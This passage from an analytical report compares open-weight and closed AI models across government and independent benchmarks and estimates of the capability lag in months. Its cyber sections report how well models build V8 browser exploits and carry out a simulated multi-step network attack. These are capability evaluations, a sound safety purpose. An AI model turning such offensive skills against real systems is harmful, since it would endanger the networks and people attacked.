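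The December table also includes independent scores for R1. R1 scored 72.6 on GPQA, close to the 71.5 that DeepSeek had reported, but only 25.4 on SWE-bench Verified, about half of DeepSeek's 49.2. DeepSeek had used Agentless, a scaffold that leads the model through a fixed series of steps, while CAISI used a ReAct agent, which has to choose each step itself. This difference probably explains much of the drop, since R1 was poor at using tools. CAISI did not test o1, so it is unclear whether o1's score would have dropped as much. But R1's near-tie with o1 on SWE-bench Verified evidently depended on a scaffold that left little of the planning to R1.

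### Cyber tests by two governments

ExploitBench covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the number of stages the model reaches out of 16, from triggering the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice.

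*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from this test and from "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The two institutes tested K3 in July, before Moonshot released the weights, and the hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests.

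| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | not stated as a number |
| Flaws for which the model could run any code | 0 of 41 | not stated as a number | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps reached in The Last Ones, on average | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

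UK AISI had also tested open-weight models by itself. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 short security tasks, at all four levels of difficulty. On The Last Ones, a longer task, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with the older Opus 4.5. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker closed model, on the long one.

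### Why the gaps are so uneven

Scores on public questions are close partly because of saturation: the best models all score near the maximum. On GPQA Diamond, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, which means V4 Pro gave two and a half times as many wrong answers. GPT-5.5's odds (right answers divided by wrong ones) were 2.7 times V4 Pro's on GPQA Diamond and 4.4 times on ARC-AGI-2, so the two gaps differ less in odds than in percentage points. Saturation doesn't explain the comparison with Opus 4.6, whose odds are nearly equal to V4 Pro's on GPQA Diamond but twice as high on ARC-AGI-2.

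If contamination were the main cause, open-weight models should do well on public tests of every kind and fall behind on unpublished ones. PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 fit this prediction, as does the contrast between the two software tests, since V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by only 5 points on the public SWE-bench Verified. The cyber tests don't fit it. Although both are public, V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, and GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 17 points on ExploitBench. The cyber results aren't conclusive, because a leaked question helps most when its solution has leaked too, and a working attack may be harder to find online than the answer to a competition problem.

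Closed models can also improve on a public test without improving on PortBench. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79% to 87.1%, but its PortBench score rose only from 60% to 60.7%. With a standard error of 4 points, PortBench could have missed a modest improvement. Still, the result is a reason not to blame the difference between scores on public and unpublished tests only on the developers of open-weight models.

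A weakness in agentic work, where a model has to choose its own steps and recover from mistakes over a long task, would explain the low scores on PortBench and both cyber tests. R1's fall on SWE-bench Verified supports this, as do CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking. That model beat Anthropic's older Opus 4 by 5 points on GPQA and 11 on SMT 2025 but trailed it by more than 10 on SWE-bench Verified, so a model can be better than another at answering questions and worse at agentic work. But agentic weakness can't explain V4 Pro's low score on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles don't require an agent. It's also unclear why a model stalls in a simulated attack. UK AISI points out that it may lack the security skill for the next step or be unable to sustain a long plan.

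Narrow training on popular tests could explain more of the scores. Developers of reasoning models train heavily on mathematics, science questions and repairs to public software, and V4 Pro did best on tests of those skills. DeepSeek's table did not include ARC-AGI-2, PortBench or the cyber tests. However, uneven training could explain almost any uneven set of scores, so this explanation needs a more direct test.

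Z.ai's next model came close to providing one. Z.ai had reported no cyber scores for GLM-5.2. In August it released GLM-5.3, which Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) says was trained specifically for cyber tasks. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai's own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 was 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. About a month earlier, CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, although under different conditions. The two models share a 743-billion-parameter base, and KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that a Z.ai co-founder attributed the gains to further training. KrASIA also quotes Z.ai describing the cyber skills as "emergent", which would make them at least partly a by-product of training on code.

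Outside testers confirmed that GLM-5.3 had improved. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model's ability to develop attack code to be more than double its predecessor's. GLM-5.3's improvement relative to closed models was smaller on long attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but it still trailed the leading models.

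Much of the cyber gap in July was therefore probably due to training that Z.ai had not yet given GLM-5.2. The gap is still real, because a model with little training in a kind of work is worse at it. The scores fit a difference in ability that is greatest on long tasks and in areas where the developers of open-weight models had trained less. Contamination probably accounts for a smaller share, mainly on SWE-bench Verified.

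### Objections to the government tests

The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, has an interest in the results. CAISI's announcement of its 2025 DeepSeek evaluation quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI now has a new name, and its page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists among its duties assessing "adversary" systems and ensuring US dominance of international standards.

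CAISI's best defence is that it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. Outsiders have only its word for this, and the list can still change between evaluations, as it did between May and July. But CAISI also helped the Chinese models by using Z.ai's mathematics prompt, which raised GLM-5.2's scores, and by reporting that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks. In cyber skills, CAISI and UK AISI's short tasks both put GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6. The British result supports CAISI's, though the two institutes work together and are not wholly independent.

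Keeping PortBench's tasks secret protects it from contamination but also prevents outsiders from checking it. CAISI has published no example tasks, though in May it promised a fuller description later. Outsiders can't tell whether some of the tasks are faulty, as OpenAI found many in SWE-bench Verified to be. NIST has issued draft advice on running benchmarks, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* describes, but general advice doesn't allow anyone to verify a particular score. CAISI could let another institute run PortBench under a confidentiality agreement.

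Test questions may also be less secure with closed models. CAISI runs open-weight models on its own servers but sends the tasks to closed models through outside services. If the developer of a closed model kept those tasks and trained on them, its next model would have an unfair advantage. There is no evidence that this has happened, and it could not explain scores from the first time the tasks were sent to that developer's models.

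CAISI controls the scaffold and the token budget to make scores comparable. But a single scaffold can put some models at a disadvantage, and a fixed budget lowers the scores of models that write a great deal before they act. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers'. Z.ai tested its own model under looser conditions. On CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws, it ran GLM-5.3 in Claude Code with no time limit, according to the model card, *GLM-5.3*. UK AISI says its own tests probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

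The scaffold would need a large effect to explain the PortBench results. GLM-5.2 is 19 points behind on PortBench, while changing scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.1 moved its score by less than 2 points and Opus 4.8's by about 6. R1's loss of 24 points on SWE-bench Verified shows that larger effects are possible when a model is poor at using tools. Rerunning PortBench with each developer's preferred scaffold would show how much of the gap is due to the scaffold.

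PortBench has enough tasks to establish a gap of 19 points, but not enough to separate GLM-5.2 from V4 Pro, which are 2 points apart. CAISI doesn't state the number of tasks, but if it calculated GLM-5.2's standard error in the usual way, there can't be more than about 120. All the tasks involve translating command-line programs, so the results may not carry over to other software work.

Other scores are less certain. CAISI gives no margin of error for ARC-AGI-2, and it estimated V4 Pro's 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond from only some of the exercises. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint assessment of K3 later that month. The difference is nearly three times the standard error CAISI reported, and neither document explains it. K3's 8-point lead over GLM-5.2 is much larger than this discrepancy, but a lead of 2 or 3 points would not be.

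## Estimates of the gap in months

The gap between closed and open-weight models varies by benchmark. To get a single figure, several groups have estimated the lag between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model doing so. Their estimates for 2026 range from about two to eight months. Much of the spread comes from which tests they chose and how they measured the lag.

### How to compute a lag

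An analyst can estimate the gap by combining many benchmark results into one score per model, finding the earliest closed model that scored at least as high as the open-weight model, and subtracting the release dates. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on the Progress Index, a scale from Artificial Analysis. Its weights came out on November 4, 2026, 64 days (about two months) after Claude Fable 5.1, the earliest closed model to score at least as high.

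The lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. On December 3, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, 93 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models that day with a score of 368, but the lag would have been the same if it had scored 340 or 400.

The same rule gives DeepSeek-R1, released on January 20, 2025, a lag of 130 days, counted from September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. R1 therefore scored no higher on this index than the better of those two models. If it had scored above both and only the full o1, released on December 5, had matched it, the lag would have been 46 days. R1 may also have scored well below the September models. The lag would be the same for any score between the previous best closed score and the one set in September.

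### CAISI's model of ability and difficulty

CAISI used item response theory to combine its results for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The method comes from educational testing, where it estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. CAISI treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as a question. In the one-parameter version that it chose, the chance that model $i$ solves task $j$ is

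$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Chatbot Arena's rating formula has the same form, with a rival model in place of the task. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table of passes and failures. CAISI's table covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

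CAISI reports ability on a scale like that of chess ratings, on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. (CAISI describes it as three times the odds for every 200 points, which is nearly the same.) GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so the ratio of their odds is

$$10^{(1260 - 800)/400} = 10^{1.15} \approx 14$$

If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, a success rate of about 93%. If V4 Pro's success rate on a task is 10%, GPT-5.5's should be about 61%, and if V4 Pro's is 90%, GPT-5.5's should be about 99%.

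The ratio applies to the odds of solving a single task, and the difference in a benchmark's total score usually looks smaller. Suppose V4 Pro has a 95% chance on half of a benchmark's tasks and a 5% chance on the other half, for a score of 50%. With 14 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would have chances of 99.6% and about 43%, for a score of 71%. Its odds calculated from the total scores would be only about 2.5 times V4 Pro's. This helps explain why the two models' scores on individual benchmarks, such as ARC-AGI-2, were much closer than a factor of 14 might suggest.

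CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is based on its finding that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6, a much newer model than GPT-5, but Opus 4.6 scored 999 on CAISI's scale, which means its odds of solving any given task were roughly three times V4 Pro's. Strictly, the estimate is of the gap between the leading Chinese and American models, but most of the leading Chinese models have open weights.

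### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines whole benchmark scores instead of individual tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The predicted score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope $\alpha_b$ reflects how varied the tasks are. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most. A model one unit above a benchmark's difficulty scores 73% if the slope is 1 and 95% if it is 3.

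Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models with results on three or fewer. The equation determines only relative positions, so the scale needs fixed points. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the public index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The method assumes that one number can represent a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is not true. Claude models did better than their capability score predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. A lag based on the index is therefore an average across skills, and a model may be further ahead or behind on some of them.

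The overall ranking doesn't depend much on Epoch's choice of benchmarks. *Messier* (2026) fitted a one-parameter model to a separate collection of results and ranked 74 models in much the same order as the ECI, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But that correlation covers both weak and strong models, while a lag depends on the order of a few models near the top, where two indexes can disagree and still have a high overall correlation.

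On Epoch's scale as of May 2026, o1 scored 142.8 and the May 2025 version of R1 scored 142.2, a difference far smaller than the margins of error. By this measure, DeepSeek had matched o1 within six months of the full model's release.

Epoch AI published its first average lag on this index in October 2025. Its headline figure was three months, and its more exact estimate was 3.5 months for the period since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag had varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, whereas Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

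Epoch AI estimated the average gap at four months for January to May 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight widening, but the evidence for a change is weak because four months is well inside the earlier confidence interval and Epoch had changed its method. The 2025 estimate averaged the lag over levels of capability, while the 2026 estimate measured how far behind the best open-weight model was on each day.

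The average gap in points also seems to have grown slightly, from 7 to 8, but the scale changed when Epoch refitted the index with new data. In October 2025, o3 at its highest effort setting scored 144.2, about 6 points below GPT-5's 150. By May 2026, its score was 147.3, less than 3 points below GPT-5, though neither model had changed.

### The estimates side by side

Other estimates cover particular skills. UK AISI used its cyber tests to find which closed models GLM-5.2 had matched, then dated those models rather than building an index. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 equalled Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the long simulated attack, it equalled Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI summarised this as a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The range understates DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag on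 the simulated attack, where even Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older, did better.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) uses a cyber version of Epoch's index to compare Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3's score as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and warn that some models' scores come from only a few tests. Barry's estimate of six to seven months counts time up to mid-October. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so its lag at release was about two months shorter, close to UK AISI's figure for short tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

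Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculates that open-weight models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. The calculation uses data from the research organisation METR, which estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it.

| Estimate | Scale | Published | Open-weight model | Lag |
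|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's figures, read by CAISI | benchmarks DeepSeek reported | May 2026 | V4 Pro | about 2 months |
| CAISI | item response model, 16 benchmarks | May 2026 | V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | ECI | October 2025 | average since January 2023 | 3 to 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI | ECI | May 2026 | average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | its own cyber tests | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
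| Mozilla | METR task lengths | September 2026 | trend across models | 4.4 months |
| Barry | cyber version of the ECI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Progress Index | December 2026 | R1 | 130 days at release |
| Raschka | Progress Index | December 2026 | K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on December 3 |

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of benchmarks affects the estimate most. CAISI and DeepSeek described the same model in the same spring, but their results imply lags that differ by six months. Sampling error can't account for this difference. If V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, the best closed-model score on CAISI's scale had risen by about 460 points in a little over eight months, or more than 50 points a month. CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro, 28 points either way, therefore corresponds to only about two weeks.

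CAISI's weighting also makes V4 Pro's lag longer. CAISI gives its five subject areas equal weight and divides each area's weight equally among its benchmarks. Among the nine benchmarks in its table for V4 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning and CTF-Archive-Diamond the only cyber test, so each counts for a fifth of the total, while each of the three mathematics tests counts for a fifteenth. V4 Pro was furthest behind on those two benchmarks and PortBench, which together carry half the weight. They would carry a third if all nine benchmarks counted equally. Equal weights for subject areas are still reasonable, because otherwise a tester could change the result by adding more mathematics tests.

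Artificial Analysis has two general indexes that work differently. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of current benchmarks. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which has nine tests in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Each category counts for 25%, but the tests within it can have different weights. Terminal-Bench 4.0 counts for 10% and its science counterpart for 15%, so command-line tasks make up a quarter of the index. By Moonshot's figures, K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra by 7.5 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which amounts to 0.75 points on the index.

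The tests in the Intelligence Index also change. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that version 4.0 replaced saturated knowledge tests with harder business tasks. Version 4.1.1 still included GPQA Diamond and SciCode, a scientific programming test, but version 5.0.1 includes neither. Scores from different versions therefore aren't on the same scale. The Progress Index, which Raschka used, is meant to solve this problem. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an item response theory estimate across the company's evaluations, using each model's highest-scoring effort setting.

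Saturation can make an estimated lag too short by hiding a difference between models. If one model solves 97% of a test and another has three times the odds of solving each question, the second solves about 99%. A plain average shows a difference of only two points. An item response model allows for a large difference in ability, but has to estimate it from a handful of questions. Faulty questions can also stop a perfect model from scoring 100%. At the other extreme, Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well so far.

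The treatment of error bars can change the estimated lag by months. Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up if the closed model isn't significantly better. To test this, it repeatedly draws a random sample of the benchmark scores and refits the index. The open-weight model must score higher in at least 5% of the samples. If Epoch instead required a higher score in the main estimate, the average lag for early 2026 would rise from four months to six.

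Under Epoch's rule, less precise measurement tends to shorten the lag because the closed model's advantage is harder to show. Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which had been out since November 18. The strict rule therefore gives a lag of at least 153 days. GPT-5.2 Pro led with 154.2 until new models arrived on February 5. If K2.6 also counts as level with that model within the margin of error, the lag falls to 74 days.

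A release-day lag of three months and an average lag of five months can describe the same models, because an open-weight model's lag is shortest on the day it comes out. Epoch's 2026 figure averages the lag over the days between releases. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release, and the weights of K3.1 Pro followed about 100 days later. If no other open-weight model had overtaken K3 in the meantime, the lag would have risen from 95 days to about 195, with an average of about 145 days, or nearly five months.

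The analyst also has to decide what counts as a release. Raschka uses the day the weights became public. K3.1 Pro had been available through Moonshot's paid service since October, so its lag would be shorter if measured to the date customers could first use it.

An estimate based on levels that open-weight models have already reached leaves out gaps that haven't yet closed. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch's cyber index in April 2026. The best open-weight model had reached only 160 by mid-October, so that gap was going to be longer than six months. UK AISI had warned in July that its own result didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

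### A forecast for December 3, 2026

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026), written in June 2026 by the founder of the AI company Doubleword, fits a trend line to open-weight models' lag on the Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since mid-2024, and the line reaches zero around December 3, 2026. Repeating the analysis on 18 measures from Artificial Analysis weakens that prediction, because their average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had shrunk the most, from 15 months to one or two, but the lag on most of the other measures had grown moderately.

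On December 3, Raschka found that open-weight models still lagged by 93 days, or about three months, which was shorter than the 18-measure average. The two analyses used different indexes, so this isn't an exact test of the forecast. On the Intelligence Index, K3.1 Pro was three points behind Claude Opus 5.5, so the forecast was wrong on that index too, though by less than the 93 days might suggest.

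Neither of Dborin's lines was a sound basis for a forecast. The Intelligence Index weights coding and agent work heavily, so a rapid catch-up in coding can reduce the overall lag it shows while other skills fall further behind. The 18-measure average doesn't combine 18 independent results, because four of the measures are themselves composites, including the Intelligence Index, and some of the others overlap with them. The average also includes MATH-500 and two versions of AIME, which no longer separate the best models.

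Any straight line fitted to a shrinking lag eventually reaches zero and then puts open-weight models ahead. Mozilla's data allow a similar calculation. In Mozilla's fit, the task length that models can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, a lag of 4.4 months would disappear in about 11 months. But the rates come from a simplified version of METR's method, and open-weight models may be improving faster partly because their developers are copying advances that others made first. That advantage would shrink as they caught up.

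### Whether each catch-up takes half as long

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research company SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that the gap widens and narrows in cycles rather than following a single trend, and that every benchmark belongs to a particular period. A closed laboratory makes an advance, then other developers work out how it was done and catch up, partly through distillation. They divide the history of language models into three eras and use about four benchmarks typical of each. They set the best score on each benchmark to 100, scale the others to match and average the results.

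| Era | Closed model to match | Open-weight model that caught up | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling, 2022–2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months, if the halving holds |
| Reasoning, 2024–2025 | o1 | R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agentic, from 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agentic, from 2025 | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

On the reasoning benchmarks, the original R1 was 12.1 points behind o1, and only the May version closed the gap. Raschka's estimate of 130 days for R1 is shorter, though both calculations start on September 12, 2024, because Raschka asked when a closed model had first reached R1's score, while Cloutier and colleagues asked when an open-weight model first reached o1's. The second method gives a longer lag after a large jump by a closed model, because an open-weight model that closes only part of the gap doesn't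 count.

The argument that the catch-up time has halved rests on three eras and depends on which models represent them. If GPT-5.2 is the model to match in the agentic era, the catch-up time falls by less than a third, from 8.5 months to 6. GPT-5.2 is a reasonable choice because it scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the researchers' own benchmarks. They preferred Opus 4.5 because most experts date the era from it.

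The starting date for o1 is also uncertain. The 8.5-month figure is counted from the release of o1-preview, but Cloutier and colleagues call the model they compared "o1". If the score is for the full version, released in December 2024, the catch-up took less than six months, and the agentic era brought little or no improvement. The estimate for the first era also depends on the comparison model. Open-weight models were slow to catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the researchers also report that DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o came out.

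The halving, even if real, applies only to the time open-weight models take to match the first model of an era. By the time R1's May version matched o1, OpenAI had released o3 and Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI and Anthropic have also sped up, together releasing a model every 51 days on average in the agentic era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era. A shorter catch-up time can therefore still leave several newer closed models ahead. Cloutier and colleagues report that K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on their benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable for their own work.

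### Unreleased models and the size of the gap

All these lags depend on release dates, and a laboratory can finish a model long before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They also estimate that 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable 5, if Mythos finished in mid-February 2026. Open-weight developers hold models back too. If $L$ is the lag between releases, and $h_c$ and $h_o$ are the times for which the closed and open-weight developers held their models, the lag between the ends of training is

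$$L_{\text{training}} = L + h_c - h_o$$

If a closed model was held for 114 days before release and an open-weight model for 30, K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days becomes 148, more than twice the published figure. The 30 days are only an illustration, because holding times are mostly secret. Some models never appear in the calculation. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch likewise warns that its estimate may be too low because the leading closed laboratories don't always release their best models. A closed laboratory could therefore have a much larger lead internally than the three-month lag between released models.

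A lag in months also doesn't show how much better the closed models are. If the best closed models improve at a rate $v$, a lag of $L$ corresponds to a gap in ability of roughly

$$\text{gap} \approx v \times L$$

If progress speeds up and the lag in months stays the same, the capability gap grows. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on their original scale, so a four-month lag equaled about 0.18 units. By their conversion from capability to task length, the closed model could handle tasks about twice as long as the open model could. If progress doubled to 1.1 units a year, the same lag would equal 0.37 units, and the closed model could handle tasks nearly four times as long.

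The difference in hours between the tasks that closed and open-weight models can handle can grow even if the lag in months and the doubling time stay the same. At the 4.4-month lag that Mozilla estimates, closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. When the best closed model can handle a 12-hour task, the best open-weight model can handle about 7 hours. If the closed model later reaches 120 hours, the open-weight model will reach 69, and the difference will have grown from 5 hours of skilled work to 51.

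## Later benchmarks, paid work and safety behaviour

Most lag estimates rely on well-known benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues point out that a developer can easily raise its score on a public benchmark by building training environments that closely mimic the test's tasks. Tasks that developers are unlikely to have trained for are a better check on whether two models are equal. Three studies from 2026 used such tasks from biomedical research, quantum programming and cancer care.

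### Biomedical findings newer than the models

*BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) contains 25 tasks built from biomedical studies first published between July and September 2026. All eight models tested have earlier knowledge cutoffs, according to their developers. Each task gives an agent a research question and the name of a public data source. The agent has up to 90 minutes to download the data, write the analysis and report a result. The agent passes if its main estimate falls within the original paper's 95% confidence interval. If the paper reports only an association, the agent must get the direction and statistical significance right. The search tools block the original paper and return only records dated before the cutoff.

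An agent could also pass by guessing. The researchers gave GPT-6 Sol only the questions from 2,131 recent papers. It reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings, yet correctly predicted the direction and significance of 83% of those that showed an effect. Li and colleagues therefore ran every model with and without data, three times each. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed.

| Model | Weights | Without data | With data | Average turns with data |
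|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 50.7 | 94.7 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | closed | 40.0 | 94.7 | 117 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 46.7 | 93.3 | 85 |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 26.7 | 81.3 | 65 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | open | 25.3 | 76.0 | 81 |
| GPT-6 Luna | closed | 24.0 | 74.7 | 64 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | open | 26.7 | 66.7 | 43 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | open | 24.0 | 56.0 | 97 |

GLM-5.3 trailed Astra by 13 points with data, or between three and four tasks out of 25. The paper's margins of error, 2.3 points for Astra and 6.1 for GLM-5.3, cover only the variation between the three repeats. If the choice of tasks is also taken into account, the standard error of the difference could be as high as 9 points. The study therefore suggests that GLM-5.3 is behind the best closed models, but it can't establish by how much. GLM-5.3's lead over GPT-6 Luna is less than two tasks.

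Without data, GLM-5.3 was 24 points behind Astra, so the data nearly halved the gap. Astra's lead without data came from either more prior knowledge or better guesses, perhaps partly because its knowledge cutoff is three months later. GLM-5.3 gained 55 points from the data, as much as Gemini 3.8 Flash and more than Astra, though Astra had less room to improve. The test did not include Kimi K3. It measures agreement with a published result, so a sound analysis that reaches a different answer is marked wrong.

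### Quantum code for a particular version

A program written for one version of a software library may not run on another. Rasyidi and Faiz (2026), in *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions*, tested whether models write code for the version a user asks for. They gave each model 50 tasks to complete in versions 0.43, 1.3 and 2.0 of Qiskit, a toolkit for programming quantum computers. Each model made three attempts per task and version, producing 450 programs. On average, 53.9% of programs from the six closed models passed, compared with 31.4% from the ten open-weight models.

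Much of that difference comes from which models the researchers chose. The closed group includes leading models such as Claude Opus 4.7. The open-weight group includes Llama 3.3, whose training data ended before versions 1.3 and 2.0 existed, and GLM 4.7 Flash, which uses only 3 billion parameters at a time. It doesn't include GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 Pro. All six closed models have knowledge cutoffs after the release of version 2.0. Rasyidi and Faiz put only two open-weight models in that category, Kimi K2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, and Nemotron is borderline. These two averaged 47.1%, about 7 points below the closed group.

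Kimi K2 did better than four of the six closed models on version 1.3, the hardest version for nearly every model. It passed 42.0% of the time, almost level with Opus 4.7 at 43.3%. But on version 2.0, Opus 4.7 passed 85.3% of the time and Kimi K2 50.0%. The published margins of error, about 8 points either way for Kimi K2, are probably too narrow because they treat three attempts at the same task as independent.

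The scoring rule affects the comparison too. Rasyidi and Faiz fail a program that runs but triggers a warning about outdated functions. Across all runs, such warnings account for 284 of Opus 4.7's 485 failures but only 91 of Kimi K2's 697. A more lenient rule would widen the gap between the two models. The tests check that a program runs and returns something, but not that the quantum circuit is correct. A limit of 1,024 output tokens also left little room for a chain of thought, so the study mainly measures how well models remember recent versions of the toolkit.

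### Cancer treatment decisions

In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a much larger test, with 2,005 decisions in cancer care. They drew 1,586 from treatment guidelines and 419 from published reports on patients with colorectal cancer. They tested four closed models and five that they class as open-weight, all released between June 2025 and April 2026. A program scored the answers, and two oncologists agreed with 93% of the verdicts they checked.

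| Model | Weights | Guideline decisions correct | Cost of the full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 37.2% | $20.68 |
| GLM-5.1 | open | 32.5% | $3.73 |
| GLM-5 | open | 32.2% | $2.07 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 30.2% | $38.60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 27.7% | $10.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 15.8% | $16.03 |

Sonnet's 4.7-point lead over GLM-5.1 is statistically significant. GPT-5.5 cost ten times as much as GLM-5.1, but the test found no statistically significant difference between the two. On the colorectal cases, GLM-5.1 scored highest for matching the drugs used, with 0.338 to Sonnet's 0.280, although their margins of error overlap. The reference answer for each case is the treatment the doctor gave. Doctors tend to publish unusual cases, so a higher score here doesn't necessarily mean better medical advice.

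The models also differ in ways the totals don't show. In about 84% of the guideline decisions, the correct response is to ask for more information, which favours cautious models. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro committed too early in about 21% of the guideline decisions, while the other seven models, including all five open-weight ones, did so in 4 to 8%. But GPT-5.5 was much better at recognising which guideline pathway a patient belonged on. It was right in 19.1% of the 110 decisions that required this, compared with 2.7% for GLM-5.1.

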